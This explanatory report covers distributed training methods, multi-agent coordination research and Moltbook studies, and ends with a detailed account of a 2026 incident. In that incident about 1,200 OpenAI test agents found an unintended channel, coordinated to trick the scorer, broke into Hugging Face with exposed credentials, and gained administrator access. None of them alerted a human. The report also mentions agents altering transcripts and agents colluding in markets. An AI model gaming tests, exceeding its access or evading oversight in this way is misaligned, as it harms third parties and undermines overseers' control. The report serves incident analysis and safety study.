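Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, measured the effect of longer gaps using eight copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They report perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens the model's prediction is spread across, so lower is better. The computing times come from a simulation of links carrying 100 megabits a second.

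| Steps between exchanges | Perplexity | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 17.5 | 1% |
| 100 | 18.7 | 36% |
| 500 | 22.7 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 28.2 | 85% |

This looks much worse than the original DiLoCo results, in which 500 steps between exchanges did little harm. The short run may be part of the reason, because it had about 19,000 steps, so with a gap of 1,000 the copies made only 19 exchanges. Model size may also matter. The original experiments used models of at most 400 million parameters, and Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues found that long gaps hurt their larger models more.

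Adding participants also makes training less effective. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, trained a model of 178 million parameters with up to 128 copies, keeping the total computing the same. DiLoCo's loss was about 2 per cent higher than that of ordinary training with eight copies, and 16.5 per cent higher with 128. In an earlier result, according to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight was like losing a third of the computing power. If the trend continued to 10,000 sites, they would need six times as much computing as a single data centre to reach the same quality.

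Better averaging recovers some of this. Horoi and colleagues noticed that DiLoCo resembles model merging, in which engineers combine several specialised versions of a model into one. They borrowed a technique from it that splits the average change to each layer into separate directions and makes them all equally strong. With 128 copies, this reduced the penalty from 16.5 to 9.7 per cent. Nearly all the benefit came from weakening the few strongest directions.

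A model trained with DiLoCo can also have a similar loss to one trained the ordinary way and still do worse after later training. In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) used DiLoCo to train a small chatbot with 550 million parameters. After the first phase of training, it scored 0.179 on a set of general tests, compared with 0.207 for ordinary training. After the later phases, which teach a model to hold conversations and follow instructions, it scored 0.016 on a chat test, compared with 0.119 for ordinary training. Switching to ordinary training for the later phases did not help.

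Acker and colleagues call the damage irreversible, but it may occur only in small models or with the settings they used. They note that DiLoCo's penalty usually shrinks as models grow. Google's team reports that Decoupled DiLoCo does not hinder later training, and Lidin and colleagues turned Covenant-72B into a chatbot that performed about as well as similar ones. Acker's experiment is still a good reason to test the finished model rather than rely on its loss.

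### Doing without a centre

Most of these systems scatter the computing but keep some central part. In Decoupled DiLoCo, that part is the syncer. Covenant-72B let anyone with the right hardware join, but the validator chose whose work to include, and participants exchanged their differences through storage run by one company, Cloudflare. Basic DiLoCo can work without a central program, but then every participant has to join the same averaging step, and one broken link can force all of them to restart the exchange.

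Gossip methods don't require the copies of a model to agree exactly. In the simplest version, participants form random pairs and each pair averages its weights. Suppose four copies have the values 1, 3, 5 and 7 for one weight. If 1 pairs with 7 and 3 with 5, all four copies agree on 4. If 1 pairs with 3 and 5 with 7, the values become 2, 2, 6 and 6, and another round with different partners can bring them all to 4. With M copies, one round leaves on average (M − 2) ÷ (2(M − 1)) of the squared disagreement, which is a third for four copies and approaches a half for large groups. A missed exchange only leaves the copies somewhat further apart than they would have been.

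Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues divide each exchange into two parts. Copies mix their weights from the previous round in the background while they continue training, and then pause briefly to mix their latest changes. Either part can use random pairs or an average over everyone. They compared the combinations with eight copies, 30 billion tokens, an exchange every 100 steps and simulated links of 200 megabits a second:

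| Method | Perplexity | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.9 | 1% |
| DiLoCo | 15.5 | 53% |
| Random pairs for both parts | 15.8 | 66% |
| Full average in the background, then random pairs | 15.6 | 66% |
| Full average in the background only | 15.9 | 100% |

They estimate that training on a trillion tokens would take about 16 weeks with the last method and 29 with DiLoCo. But only the version that uses random pairs for both parts avoids averaging over the whole group. It was also the only one that kept its full speed at every bandwidth in simulations where 5 per cent of communications failed.

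That version did less well as the group grew. After 10 billion tokens, its perplexity was 4 per cent higher than DiLoCo's with eight copies and 11 per cent higher with sixteen. In a group of thousands, a useful change would take many rounds to reach every copy, and the copies would keep drifting apart in the meantime.

Gossip also leaves some decisions centralized. All the copies in these experiments began with the same weights, and the researchers chose the model's design, the training text and the schedule. Strangers using the method would have to accept someone's choices before they started. They would probably also need a substitute for Covenant-72B's validator, since a saboteur's changes could otherwise spread from pair to pair.

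## Can many separate agents think and act as one?

Separate agents exchange only text, unlike copies of a model in training, so they can cooperate even if rival companies built them. Tomašev and colleagues argue that general intelligence may first appear in a network of such agents, a hypothesis they call patchwork AGI.

### The patchwork hypothesis

Their example is a financial report. An orchestrator asks one agent to search for market news and company filings. A second extracts the revenue and profit from the filings, and a third, which can run code, analyses the trends. The orchestrator then writes the summary. Each agent lacks a skill or tool that the report needs, so none could have produced it alone.

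Agents can have different skills even if they use the same model. Developers add software to a model that gives it tools and makes it follow certain steps, and software that makes an agent better at accounting may make it worse at other work. Businesses would also buy cheaper, specialised agents even if one model could do everything, because they rarely need the most powerful model for a routine task.

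The network's growth would depend on how much work it takes to join. If connecting an agent to others takes weeks of engineering, the network will stay sparse. If common standards remove nearly all of that work, Tomašev and colleagues think the network could become complex faster than anyone could build safeguards. General intelligence might then develop gradually, or appear suddenly when somebody introduces a better orchestrator.

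The idea has a precedent in Comprehensive AI Services, a model published in 2019 by the engineer Eric Drexler. He argued that superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from many coordinated services, each limited to a task, than from one all-purpose agent. This can sound reassuring because a translation service, for example, needs no goals beyond translating. Tomašev and colleagues are more concerned about harm from interactions between services, which can occur even when each service works as intended.

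Some researchers expect no clear moment when separate agents become a single intelligence, so they suggest watching three things: the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities, and whether stable, busy clusters form in the record of which agents contact which. They call these clusters "intelligence cores". A company could look for them among its own agents, but finding them across the internet would be much harder because no one holds the whole record.

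The hypothesis rests partly on the weakness of single agents, and that part is now out of date. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could not manage software tasks that take a skilled person more than three hours. A model counts as managing a task if it succeeds half the time. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), and said that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. The more a single agent can do, the less likely it is that a network will reach general intelligence first, though this doesn't affect the argument from cost.

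### A group that contradicts itself

Capable agents can still form an incoherent group. The philosophers List and Pettit point out that a group agent needs consistent judgements, which voting doesn't guarantee.

Suppose three agents have to decide whether to book a flat for the family's holiday. They should book it only if the flat is free that week (p) and the whole trip costs less than 2,000 euros (q). They have checked different websites and reached different conclusions:

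| | p: the flat is free | q: the trip is under 2,000 euros | p and q: book it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, but the group believes that the flat is free, that the price is right, and that these are not both true. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. If the agents chose their answers to p and q by tossing coins, a group of three would contradict itself in 6 of the 64 possible cases, or about 9 per cent. In very large groups the figure approaches 25 per cent. Real agents don't toss coins, but better reasoning would not remove the problem, since no agent in the example made a mistake in logic. The agents might remove it by showing one another their evidence.

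The group could vote only on the dates and the price, and let those results settle whether to book. It would then book the flat, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. Or it could vote only on whether to book, and decide against it. But it could give no reason, because most members accept the dates and most accept the price. It could also let an orchestrator decide, which makes the group consistent by replacing its judgement with one member's.

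In 2002 List and Pettit proved that a voting rule will sometimes produce a contradiction or fail to give an answer if it has to accept any consistent set of opinions, treat all members equally, and decide every question in the same way, using only the votes on that question. To stay consistent, a group therefore needs more than votes, such as a record of what it has already accepted and a procedure for checking new decisions against it. Such a group can hold a view that most of its members reject, so testing the members one at a time may not show what the group will do. This possibility is also a large part of List and Pettit's case for treating the group as an agent in its own right.

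### How agents find and call one another

Two published standards handle most of the practical side. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), from 2025, connects it to other agents. If the family's holiday agent needs train tickets, the process might go like this:

1. The holiday agent downloads an "agent card" from a railway company's website. This is a short file that lists what the company's booking agent can do, where to send requests and how to log in.
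2. It sends its request through A2A. The booking agent opens a numbered task and reports whether it is working, needs more information or has finished.
3. The booking agent uses MCP to get a list of the railway's tools, with a description of each and the inputs it requires. It picks the timetable search, sends the dates and receives the trains.
4. It returns the result to the holiday agent, which continues planning.

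The two agents can work together without information about each other's model or instructions. That makes them easy to connect, but they still lack much of what would make them one system. The railway's own staff wrote the card, so it doesn't prove that the booking agent does what the card says. A login identifies the other party but doesn't show that it is honest. The standards also don't give the agents a shared memory that outlasts the task, or a shared aim. The family wants a cheap ticket, and the railway may have told its agent to sell expensive ones.

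Tomašev and colleagues propose external measures to supply the missing trust. A public register would link every agent to its legal owner, and agents would build reputations. Before taking on an important task, an agent would have to put down a deposit, which it would lose if an independent check found malice or negligence.

Common aims are harder to arrange, even among agents that communicate well. *CollabSim* (2026) describes a group of agents that could each put money into a shared pot or double it for themselves with no risk. They discussed the choice, understood one another and agreed to take the private return, which left the group worse off.

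Agents can also act together when nobody wants them to. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, cite market experiments in which language-model agents divided up the goods or competed less without being told to. Each agent was pursuing the goal its operator had set, so inspecting them one at a time would have found nothing wrong. This kind of collusion is joint action, but it is narrow and lasts only while it serves each agent's own goal.

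### Pairs, hubs and boards

The number of channels grows very differently depending on how a group communicates. If each of n agents has a direct link to every other, the group needs

n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

links. That is 45 for ten agents and 499,500 for a thousand. With a central hub, a thousand agents need only 1,000 links, one each. They could also all read and write on one shared board.

The links add little burden, but reading the messages is a bigger problem. If each of the thousand agents sends a 100-token progress report to all the others, each agent has to read about 100,000 tokens per round. That would take up most of a 128,000-token request, the size used in the earlier estimate of how many instances Colossus 2 could run. Together, the agents would read about 100 million tokens per round.

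With a hub, only the hub has to read all the reports. But if it writes a separate 100-token instruction to each of a thousand agents, at 35 tokens a second, it will need 48 minutes. If the hub fails, everything stops, and if it misunderstands a report, it may mislead the whole group. Layers of coordinators would spread the load. With ten agents or coordinators under each coordinator, a thousand agents would need 111 coordinators. But every layer would have to summarise what it received, so the top coordinator might never receive a detail that mattered.

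A board has no such bottleneck, but if every agent reads every post, they still read the same 100 million tokens in total. Agents therefore have to search for the posts that concern them, and they may miss some. Two agents can also start the same job at the same moment unless software lets one of them reserve it. One false post can mislead every agent, and whoever runs the board can delete the whole board. Boards can still work on a large scale. METR found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had used one without permission in July 2026.

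### Do teams beat one agent?

A team of agents may do better than a single agent simply because it uses more computing. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its research tool, in which Claude Opus 4 led a team of smaller Claude Sonnet 4 subagents, scored 90.2 per cent higher than Claude Opus 4 alone on an internal test of research questions. It also reported that a team typically used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about 4 times as many. Anthropic attributed much of the team's advantage to the extra tokens, so the result doesn't show that a team is better for the same amount of computing.

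Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made a more controlled comparison with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave single agents and teams of up to four the same tools and instructions, and the same maximum number of reasoning rounds in total. The teams had four structures. In the independent structure, agents worked alone and a program joined their answers together. In the centralised one, an orchestrator directed them. Decentralised agents debated with one another, and hybrid teams had both an orchestrator and some direct contact. Across six sets of tasks, this gave 260 combinations:

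| Tasks | Single agent's score | Best team's score | Worst team's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | About 55% (independent) |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | About 21% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | About 56% (independent) |
| Operating a computer by typed commands | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralised) |
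| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

On average, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents, but results varied enormously between tasks. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulation while another studied the company's filings and a third its operations. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall in three short steps: look up the recipe, place the stone and craft the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, although looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. Messages between the agents used up effort they needed for planning.

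Kim and colleagues matched the number of rounds in this comparison, but not the total computing. They estimate that teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance, so some of the gain in financial analysis may come from extra computing. The smallest differences in the table also mean little, because the software and typed-command tests used only 20 tasks per combination.

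Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. The office tasks show that this is only a tendency, but it counts against the patchwork hypothesis. As models improve, single agents will pass that level on more tasks, and teams will add less. Teams could still matter for tasks that remain too hard for any single agent.

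In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) came closer to giving single agents and teams equal computing by limiting the tokens each could spend on reasoning. Their questions required several facts in sequence, such as a building's architect, then her birthplace, then that town's river. A single agent could use the whole budget, while each of the five kinds of team had to divide it among its members. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0 per cent and the best kind of team 38.0. The single agent was best or statistically tied for best at every budget except the smallest. Teams did better at that budget, 100 tokens, when the models could hardly reason at all.

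They explain the result with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything that a single agent has in front of it, and M the messages that a team produces from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message can lose information about the answer, but can't add any that was not in C. If the first agent reports that the architect was Danish and leaves out her home town, the next agent can't recover it from the message.

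The theorem assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of the information it has. Real models overlook facts in long documents, so a team that divides the reading sensibly may do better, as Tran and Kiela acknowledge. The theorem also doesn't apply if the team collects information that a single agent would never have had. Ten agents that have each read a different long book know more between them than one agent with room for only one book. This case matters more for a networked intelligence, because its information would be scattered from the start.

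### Putting the pieces together

Several experiments test scattered information directly. *Silo-Bench* (2026) gives each agent part of the data for a problem and compares the team with a single agent that has everything. It measures the cost of coordination as

1 − (team's success rate ÷ single agent's success rate)

so a team that solves 40 per cent of problems when the single agent solves 80 per cent has a cost of 0.5. All the models did worse as the number of agents grew. The agents often collected the right information but failed to combine it, and larger teams communicated more sparsely, although they had more to communicate.

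*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) finds a similar shortfall with two agents, on problems that one agent could solve if it had both agents' information. The errors often began while the agents were establishing what they knew, when some invented facts that neither agent in the pair had received. Later, they failed to ask for missing information or to use what their partner had told them.

When programmers divide work, each person's changes must fit with everyone else's. *CooperBench* (2026) gave two related programming tasks either to one agent or to two agents that could send each other messages. The pair did worse, by as much as 50 per cent with leading models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and sending messages didn't improve its success. In a small follow-up with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 with three and 30.0 with four.

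The results for larger teams are less uniform. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested agents that could help one another at no loss to themselves. Doubling a group of agents based on OpenAI's o3-mini from 10 to 20 raised the number of completed tasks from 103 to 187, so each agent completed about 9 per cent fewer on average. But the group's score for cooperating efficiently fell from 95 to 47 per cent. The larger group is more useful to its owner because it completes more tasks, but its weaker cooperation makes it less like one mind.

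*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measures token use in teams of agents that build websites. The number of tokens per agent was lowest at about eight agents and rose in larger teams, where coordination took up more of the effort. This finding about efficiency doesn't rule out that a larger team could finish sooner or build something better by using more tokens.

Acting together appears to be especially hard for agents when timing matters. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) put teams of identical agents in a simulated world, where they earned only about 6 per cent of the available reward whether the setting was easy or hard. They did better on tasks that one agent could start and another could finish later than on tasks that required them to act at the same time. Larger open-weight models were not consistently better than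 smaller ones.

*CollabSim* describes one group of ten agents that had to make and trade shapes to fill orders. As the deadline approached, one agent described the team as "active but fragmented". Another stopped trading and made five kinds of shape for itself, and the group gradually split into separate producers. Although the agents had a common task and a working channel, they did badly at settling on one course of action and carrying it out together.

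Many of these experiments used models from 2025, and newer ones may coordinate better, perhaps without being much more intelligent. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes an analysis of seven popular systems for running teams of agents, which traced failures to vague roles, lost information, conflicting assumptions and stopping too soon. Human organisations have the same problems and have developed ways to reduce them. But the analysis found that clearer instructions alone did not solve the agents' problems.

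### Moltbook, or contact without a common task

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. The agents post, comment and vote, much as people do on Reddit. Well over a million registered within weeks, though far fewer took part. If contact between many capable agents were enough to produce joint thought, Moltbook would be a good place to find it.

The agents depend partly on people. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), owners write files that set each agent's beliefs, personality and posting habits. In the early weeks, posts about machine consciousness, new religions and hostility to humans attracted worldwide attention. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) found that these posts came overwhelmingly from agents that showed strong signs of direct human prompting. It uses timing to distinguish prompted posts from autonomous ones, because agents post at regular intervals unless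 people intervene.

In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what the network's agents could do together by posting problems from accounts that looked like ordinary agents. The hardest were 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. No one commented on 98.4 per cent of them. The discussion as a whole reached the right answer on only three questions (0.14 per cent), and on four it contained an individual comment that was right. Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0 per cent of the questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7 per cent. On the 35 questions that did attract comments, GPT-5.2 got five right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got seven, compared with three for the discussions.

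Easier tests made the reason clearer. In one, Li and colleagues spread the facts for a school arithmetic problem over several comments. Of 103 posts, 93 received no reply from other agents. The other 10 received 12 attempted answers, 11 of them correct. In another test, agents only had to read the last number in a thread and post the next. Of 50 posts, 35 received no reply, and only 6 of the 17 comments on the other 15 continued the count correctly.

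So the agents could often combine information but seldom tried. Moltbook didn't require them to solve a stranger's problem or reward them for doing so, and a difficult question on a busy human forum might also go unanswered. The test is therefore good evidence that contact alone doesn't make agents think together, but weak evidence of what the same agents could do with a common task.

Other studies confirm that the agents responded little to one another. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that only 3.3 per cent of the connections between agents went both ways, compared with 22 per cent on Twitter, and that most exchanges ended after the second comment. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that agents hardly adapted to feedback or to the agents they interacted with. No agent stayed influential for long, and the agents had no shared memory of the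 network's past.

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and reached a more favourable conclusion. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of the communities they posted in, and enforced those norms on others. This conflicts with the finding about feedback, though the two studies measured different things. Adopting a community's norms is some evidence that agents influence each other, but solving a problem together requires much more.

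Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* that the way agents are connected limits them more than their intelligence does. They found that a few hub agents dominated discussions on Moltbook, while other agents commented once and didn't reply to each other. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher scores mean more even participation, Moltbook scored 0.41 and face-to-face contacts at a conference scored 0.69.

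Lu and colleagues' own experiments support this only in part. They simulated simple agents that could adopt a new norm. When early adopters made up 5 per cent of the population, 91 per cent of agents ended up with the norm if they interacted in pairs, but under 2 per cent did if they interacted in threes and followed the majority. With 15 per cent early adopters, the figure for groups of three rose to 97 per cent. Interacting in larger groups therefore made it harder for a small minority to spread a norm. Lu and colleagues also tested 22 language models under fixed rules about who interacted with whom. The rules gave every model the same network shape, but the agents behaved differently depending on the model. Under identical conditions, nearly all the agents running GPT-5.4 adopted the norm and almost none of those running GLM-5 did.

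## What happened when about 1,200 agents found a shared channel?

Moltbook gave its agents a channel but no common task. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that had much the same task found a channel the company had not intended to give them. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, each in an environment it meant to isolate from the others. The agents that found the channel sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, although no person had asked them to.

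*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the agents coordinated. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI and Hugging Face have also published accounts.

### From a note to a message board

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw can't be used to reach the data. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model in its internal runs. These tasks make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents had budgets large enough to run for days, which gave those with impossible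 tasks time to look for another way to pass.

Agents had found such channels before. In May, during training, one agent left a note in a service that supplied software to all of them, asking for a missing file. Other agents found notes like this and added their own. On 27 June a monitoring tool led staff to an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings of this kind.

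| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 to 6 July | Heavy traffic from agents crashes the shared service. OpenAI replaces it, which erases the old board. |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its tests. |
| 8 July | Agents set up new boards, one of which becomes the main one. |
| 9 July | A lead coordinator takes over the main board's projects. |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds more join in. |
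| 12 July | Many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stop running. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was behind it. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack with its own agents and begins shutting down the test. |

An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 started the main board by posting a request for ideas, having concluded that its task was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. Wijk and colleagues used software to sort the board's messages by type. Of those it could sort, 53 per cent shared information or ideas, 27 per cent asked for something and 10 per cent reported results. Only about 5 per cent were explicit coordination, such as claiming a job or telling others to wait.

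### What the investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked from the contents of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. To test whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They traced 93 to the exact action and six more to a particular agent. Few participants can therefore be missing, although the transcripts lack up to a tenth of the activity.

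The investigators' interpretation is less secure. Most transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens, so they left most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The model made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. They warn that it may have made the group look more impressive and better coordinated than it was, and they could not rule out deliberate deception. Agents had also altered small parts of at least 96 transcripts during the incident.

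OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry, which excluded how the behaviour arose in training, the boards that agents had used since May, and everything after 13 July. The company could also remove non-public information from the text. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from the gaps they mark, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. But one of those gaps concerns the training of the main model, which could help explain why the agents cooperated so readily. The investigators took no payment, but they accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. They did not check OpenAI's own report, so its account of events outside the period they studied depends largely on the company's word.

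### The lead coordinator and its rules

About ten hours after the first message, an agent with the same task as the founder but a much larger budget found the board. The founder sent it a file of notes and handed over its research. The newcomer soon became the lead coordinator. It complained in its reasoning of "too many duplicate efforts" and divided the work among other agents, which often passed parts of it to others. Most of the projects aimed to trick the automated scorer into passing agents that had not solved their tasks as intended.

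Wijk and colleagues estimate that the lead coordinator sent about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active. Its share was closer to 20 per cent on 9 July and fell to about 5 per cent by 11 July, as other coordinators became busier. Of 30 agents chosen at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to its assignments, though with such a small sample the true proportion could be anywhere from about 17 to 48 per cent. The coordinator had much looser control than the lead agent in Anthropic's research tool, which settled the whole plan. Most assignments came from elsewhere, and agents also chose work for themselves.

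The agents developed rules for managing things they shared. They used "HOLD" to ask others to wait and "VETO" to forbid a proposed action, and an "owner" was responsible for an item or project. In one team, only agent B was supposed to change a shared file. The file disappeared and B did not reply. Agent D considered whether breaking the rule would be worse than leaving the file missing, and looked at what another agent had done in a similar case. It then announced a countdown and, when no one vetoed, restored the file. B later returned, thanked D and held back from making changes itself.

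Like the Sydney site that has lost contact with Frankfurt, D could not tell from the silence whether B was busy or gone. A countdown is reasonable if it gives others time to object. Another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto on a riskier proposal, received no answer and went ahead. A third agent found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a HOLD, and wrote in its reasoning that whoever did it was reckless or malicious.

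Some rules did stop agents from doing what they had planned. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset for access, and first asked for consent on the board. Another agent vetoed the email as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. Both agents were taking part in a much larger wrong at the time, or were about to, so the veto is better evidence of coordination than of good judgement.

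The board's list of messages also grew too long to read easily, as happens in any large group, so agents began to set up personal mailboxes. The first one, on 9 July, never received a message. Another agent had the same idea about five hours later, and others copied it. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action, some agents began signing messages so that others could verify who had sent them. Nineteen agents adopted signatures that day and sent 429 signed messages, though at least one recipient acted on a signed message without checking it.

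### Agents that risked their own task

Some of the group's experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them. The lead coordinator appointed long-running agents as recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to volunteer. One recruit promised to take part, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that the recruit's score was already lost and that the result could save hundreds of others. The recruit decided to go ahead, but Wijk and colleagues are not certain that it did.

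Volunteers like this one often believed that the scorer would fail them anyway, so they had little to lose. The agent that first proposed one of these experiments cancelled its own version minutes before finishing, because the benefit seemed too small for the risk. But another agent joined an experiment even though it had a very large budget left. It wrote that its own prospects might already be "near zero", which made the sacrifice rational.

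In another case, an agent agreed to a test that might stop it permanently and promised to report back. Its transcript ends right after the test. Over the next ten minutes, other agents expressed worry and then warned everyone not to repeat it. The group had learnt from the loss of one member, as an ant colony does when a scout fails to return.

Wijk and colleagues did not notice agents benefiting from the group's work without doing their share. Some agents stuck to their own tasks and a few traded favours, but most shared discoveries with no clear benefit to themselves. The agents in the shared-pot experiment, by contrast, chose private gain.

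### How the group turned to Hugging Face

The attack grew out of the agents' effort to understand the scorer. They hoped that Hugging Face held records of other attempts at the test. On 10 July one agent found working login details that people had left exposed on the internet, and early the next morning it got files out of Hugging Face's servers. A second agent did the same and posted the result. A third abandoned its own project, raised the alarm and made a place on the board for the new work. By the afternoon, most of the board's traffic was about Hugging Face.

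The lead coordinator did not order the attack, though it sent some assignments once the attack was under way. Other agents led it, and participants divided into what they called "lanes". The agents changed course much as ants follow a scent trail to food.

Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent joined, although some may have taken part only briefly. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found several overlapping reasons:

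| Reason that the agent gave | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find or steal answers. Wijk and colleagues think that learning about the scorer mattered more. In their analysis, it was the main motive for about 60 per cent of these agents, while finding solutions or records of other attempts was the main motive for 30 per cent. But they say that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that they did not have time to check the classifications.

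At least one agent judged the activity malicious and decided to stay out. Another continued but avoided anything that would delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task and carried on anyway. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

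According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing machines and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. The company had recorded more than 17,000 events and attributed them to "an autonomous AI agent system". It did not yet know which model was involved or that hundreds of separate agents had taken part. A later reconstruction, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days.

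This is how one attacker would look to a victim, but it is only weak evidence that the agents were a single attacker, since a gang of burglars may leave the same trail as one thief. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, quoted by Fortune (2026), also described one agent, which "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping what it could do.

### Was the group one intelligence?

News of the first files from Hugging Face's servers reached hundreds of agents within hours, and helpers sent tools and advice to agents running difficult experiments. But a few agents worked on the same problem without learning of one another's results, as human scientists often do.

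It is harder to tell whether the agents made a common decision. The figure of over 90 per cent does not show that they did, because nearly identical agents with the same news would often make the same choice even if none of them cared about the others. Only a quarter of the agents in the sample mentioned an assignment or a division of labour as a reason for joining the attack. Better evidence comes from cases in which an agent gave up its own plan because of the group, such as the vetoed email and the sacrificed tasks. These cases were far less numerous, and AI tools selected many of the examples.

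The agents acted together. They divided an attack into parts, shared results and took over the work of agents that disappeared. They also duplicated work, ignored holds and argued over who controlled what. Human organisations do this too, so it doesn't rule the group out as a single intelligence, but it makes the group look more like a hastily assembled company than one mind.

The evidence on survival is mixed. The founder's handover worked well. But at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, and all eleven that the analysis identified as the attack's chief coordinators were gone by early that day. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect that an outside process ended the runs, because the agents had not discussed running out of budget together. Work on Hugging Face then fell sharply, partly because it had revealed little about the scorer. A new coordinator was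 active on 13 July, and the remaining agents returned to OpenAI's shared service and gained administrator access to it.

The agents' messages outlasted them, and a later set of agents found the board and started signing messages too. OpenAI reports that on 19 July agents running a different internal model used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access. Even after the board was lost, agents built new ones within about a day of OpenAI's restart. OpenAI says that the main model had trained while the earlier boards were in use, and that training had rewarded the use of improvised channels. The tendency to set up boards was therefore probably in the model's weights, so erasing messages could not remove it.

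By the separate measure of intelligence, the group did some things its members probably could not have done alone. An agent stops running when it submits its work, so it can't learn anything that becomes available only afterwards. The group can learn it if one member submits early and the others receive it. Wijk and colleagues think that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached several of the group's milestones. They add that this is hard to judge without further experiments, and that it is unclear how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

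The group did not reach its main goal by 13 July, and it made a major mistake. According to a short summary of the investigation by Greenblatt (2026), the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. After reading the paper that described the test, they believed that the scorer would also examine how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version did not check this, so they could have passed at once, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around the check they expected.

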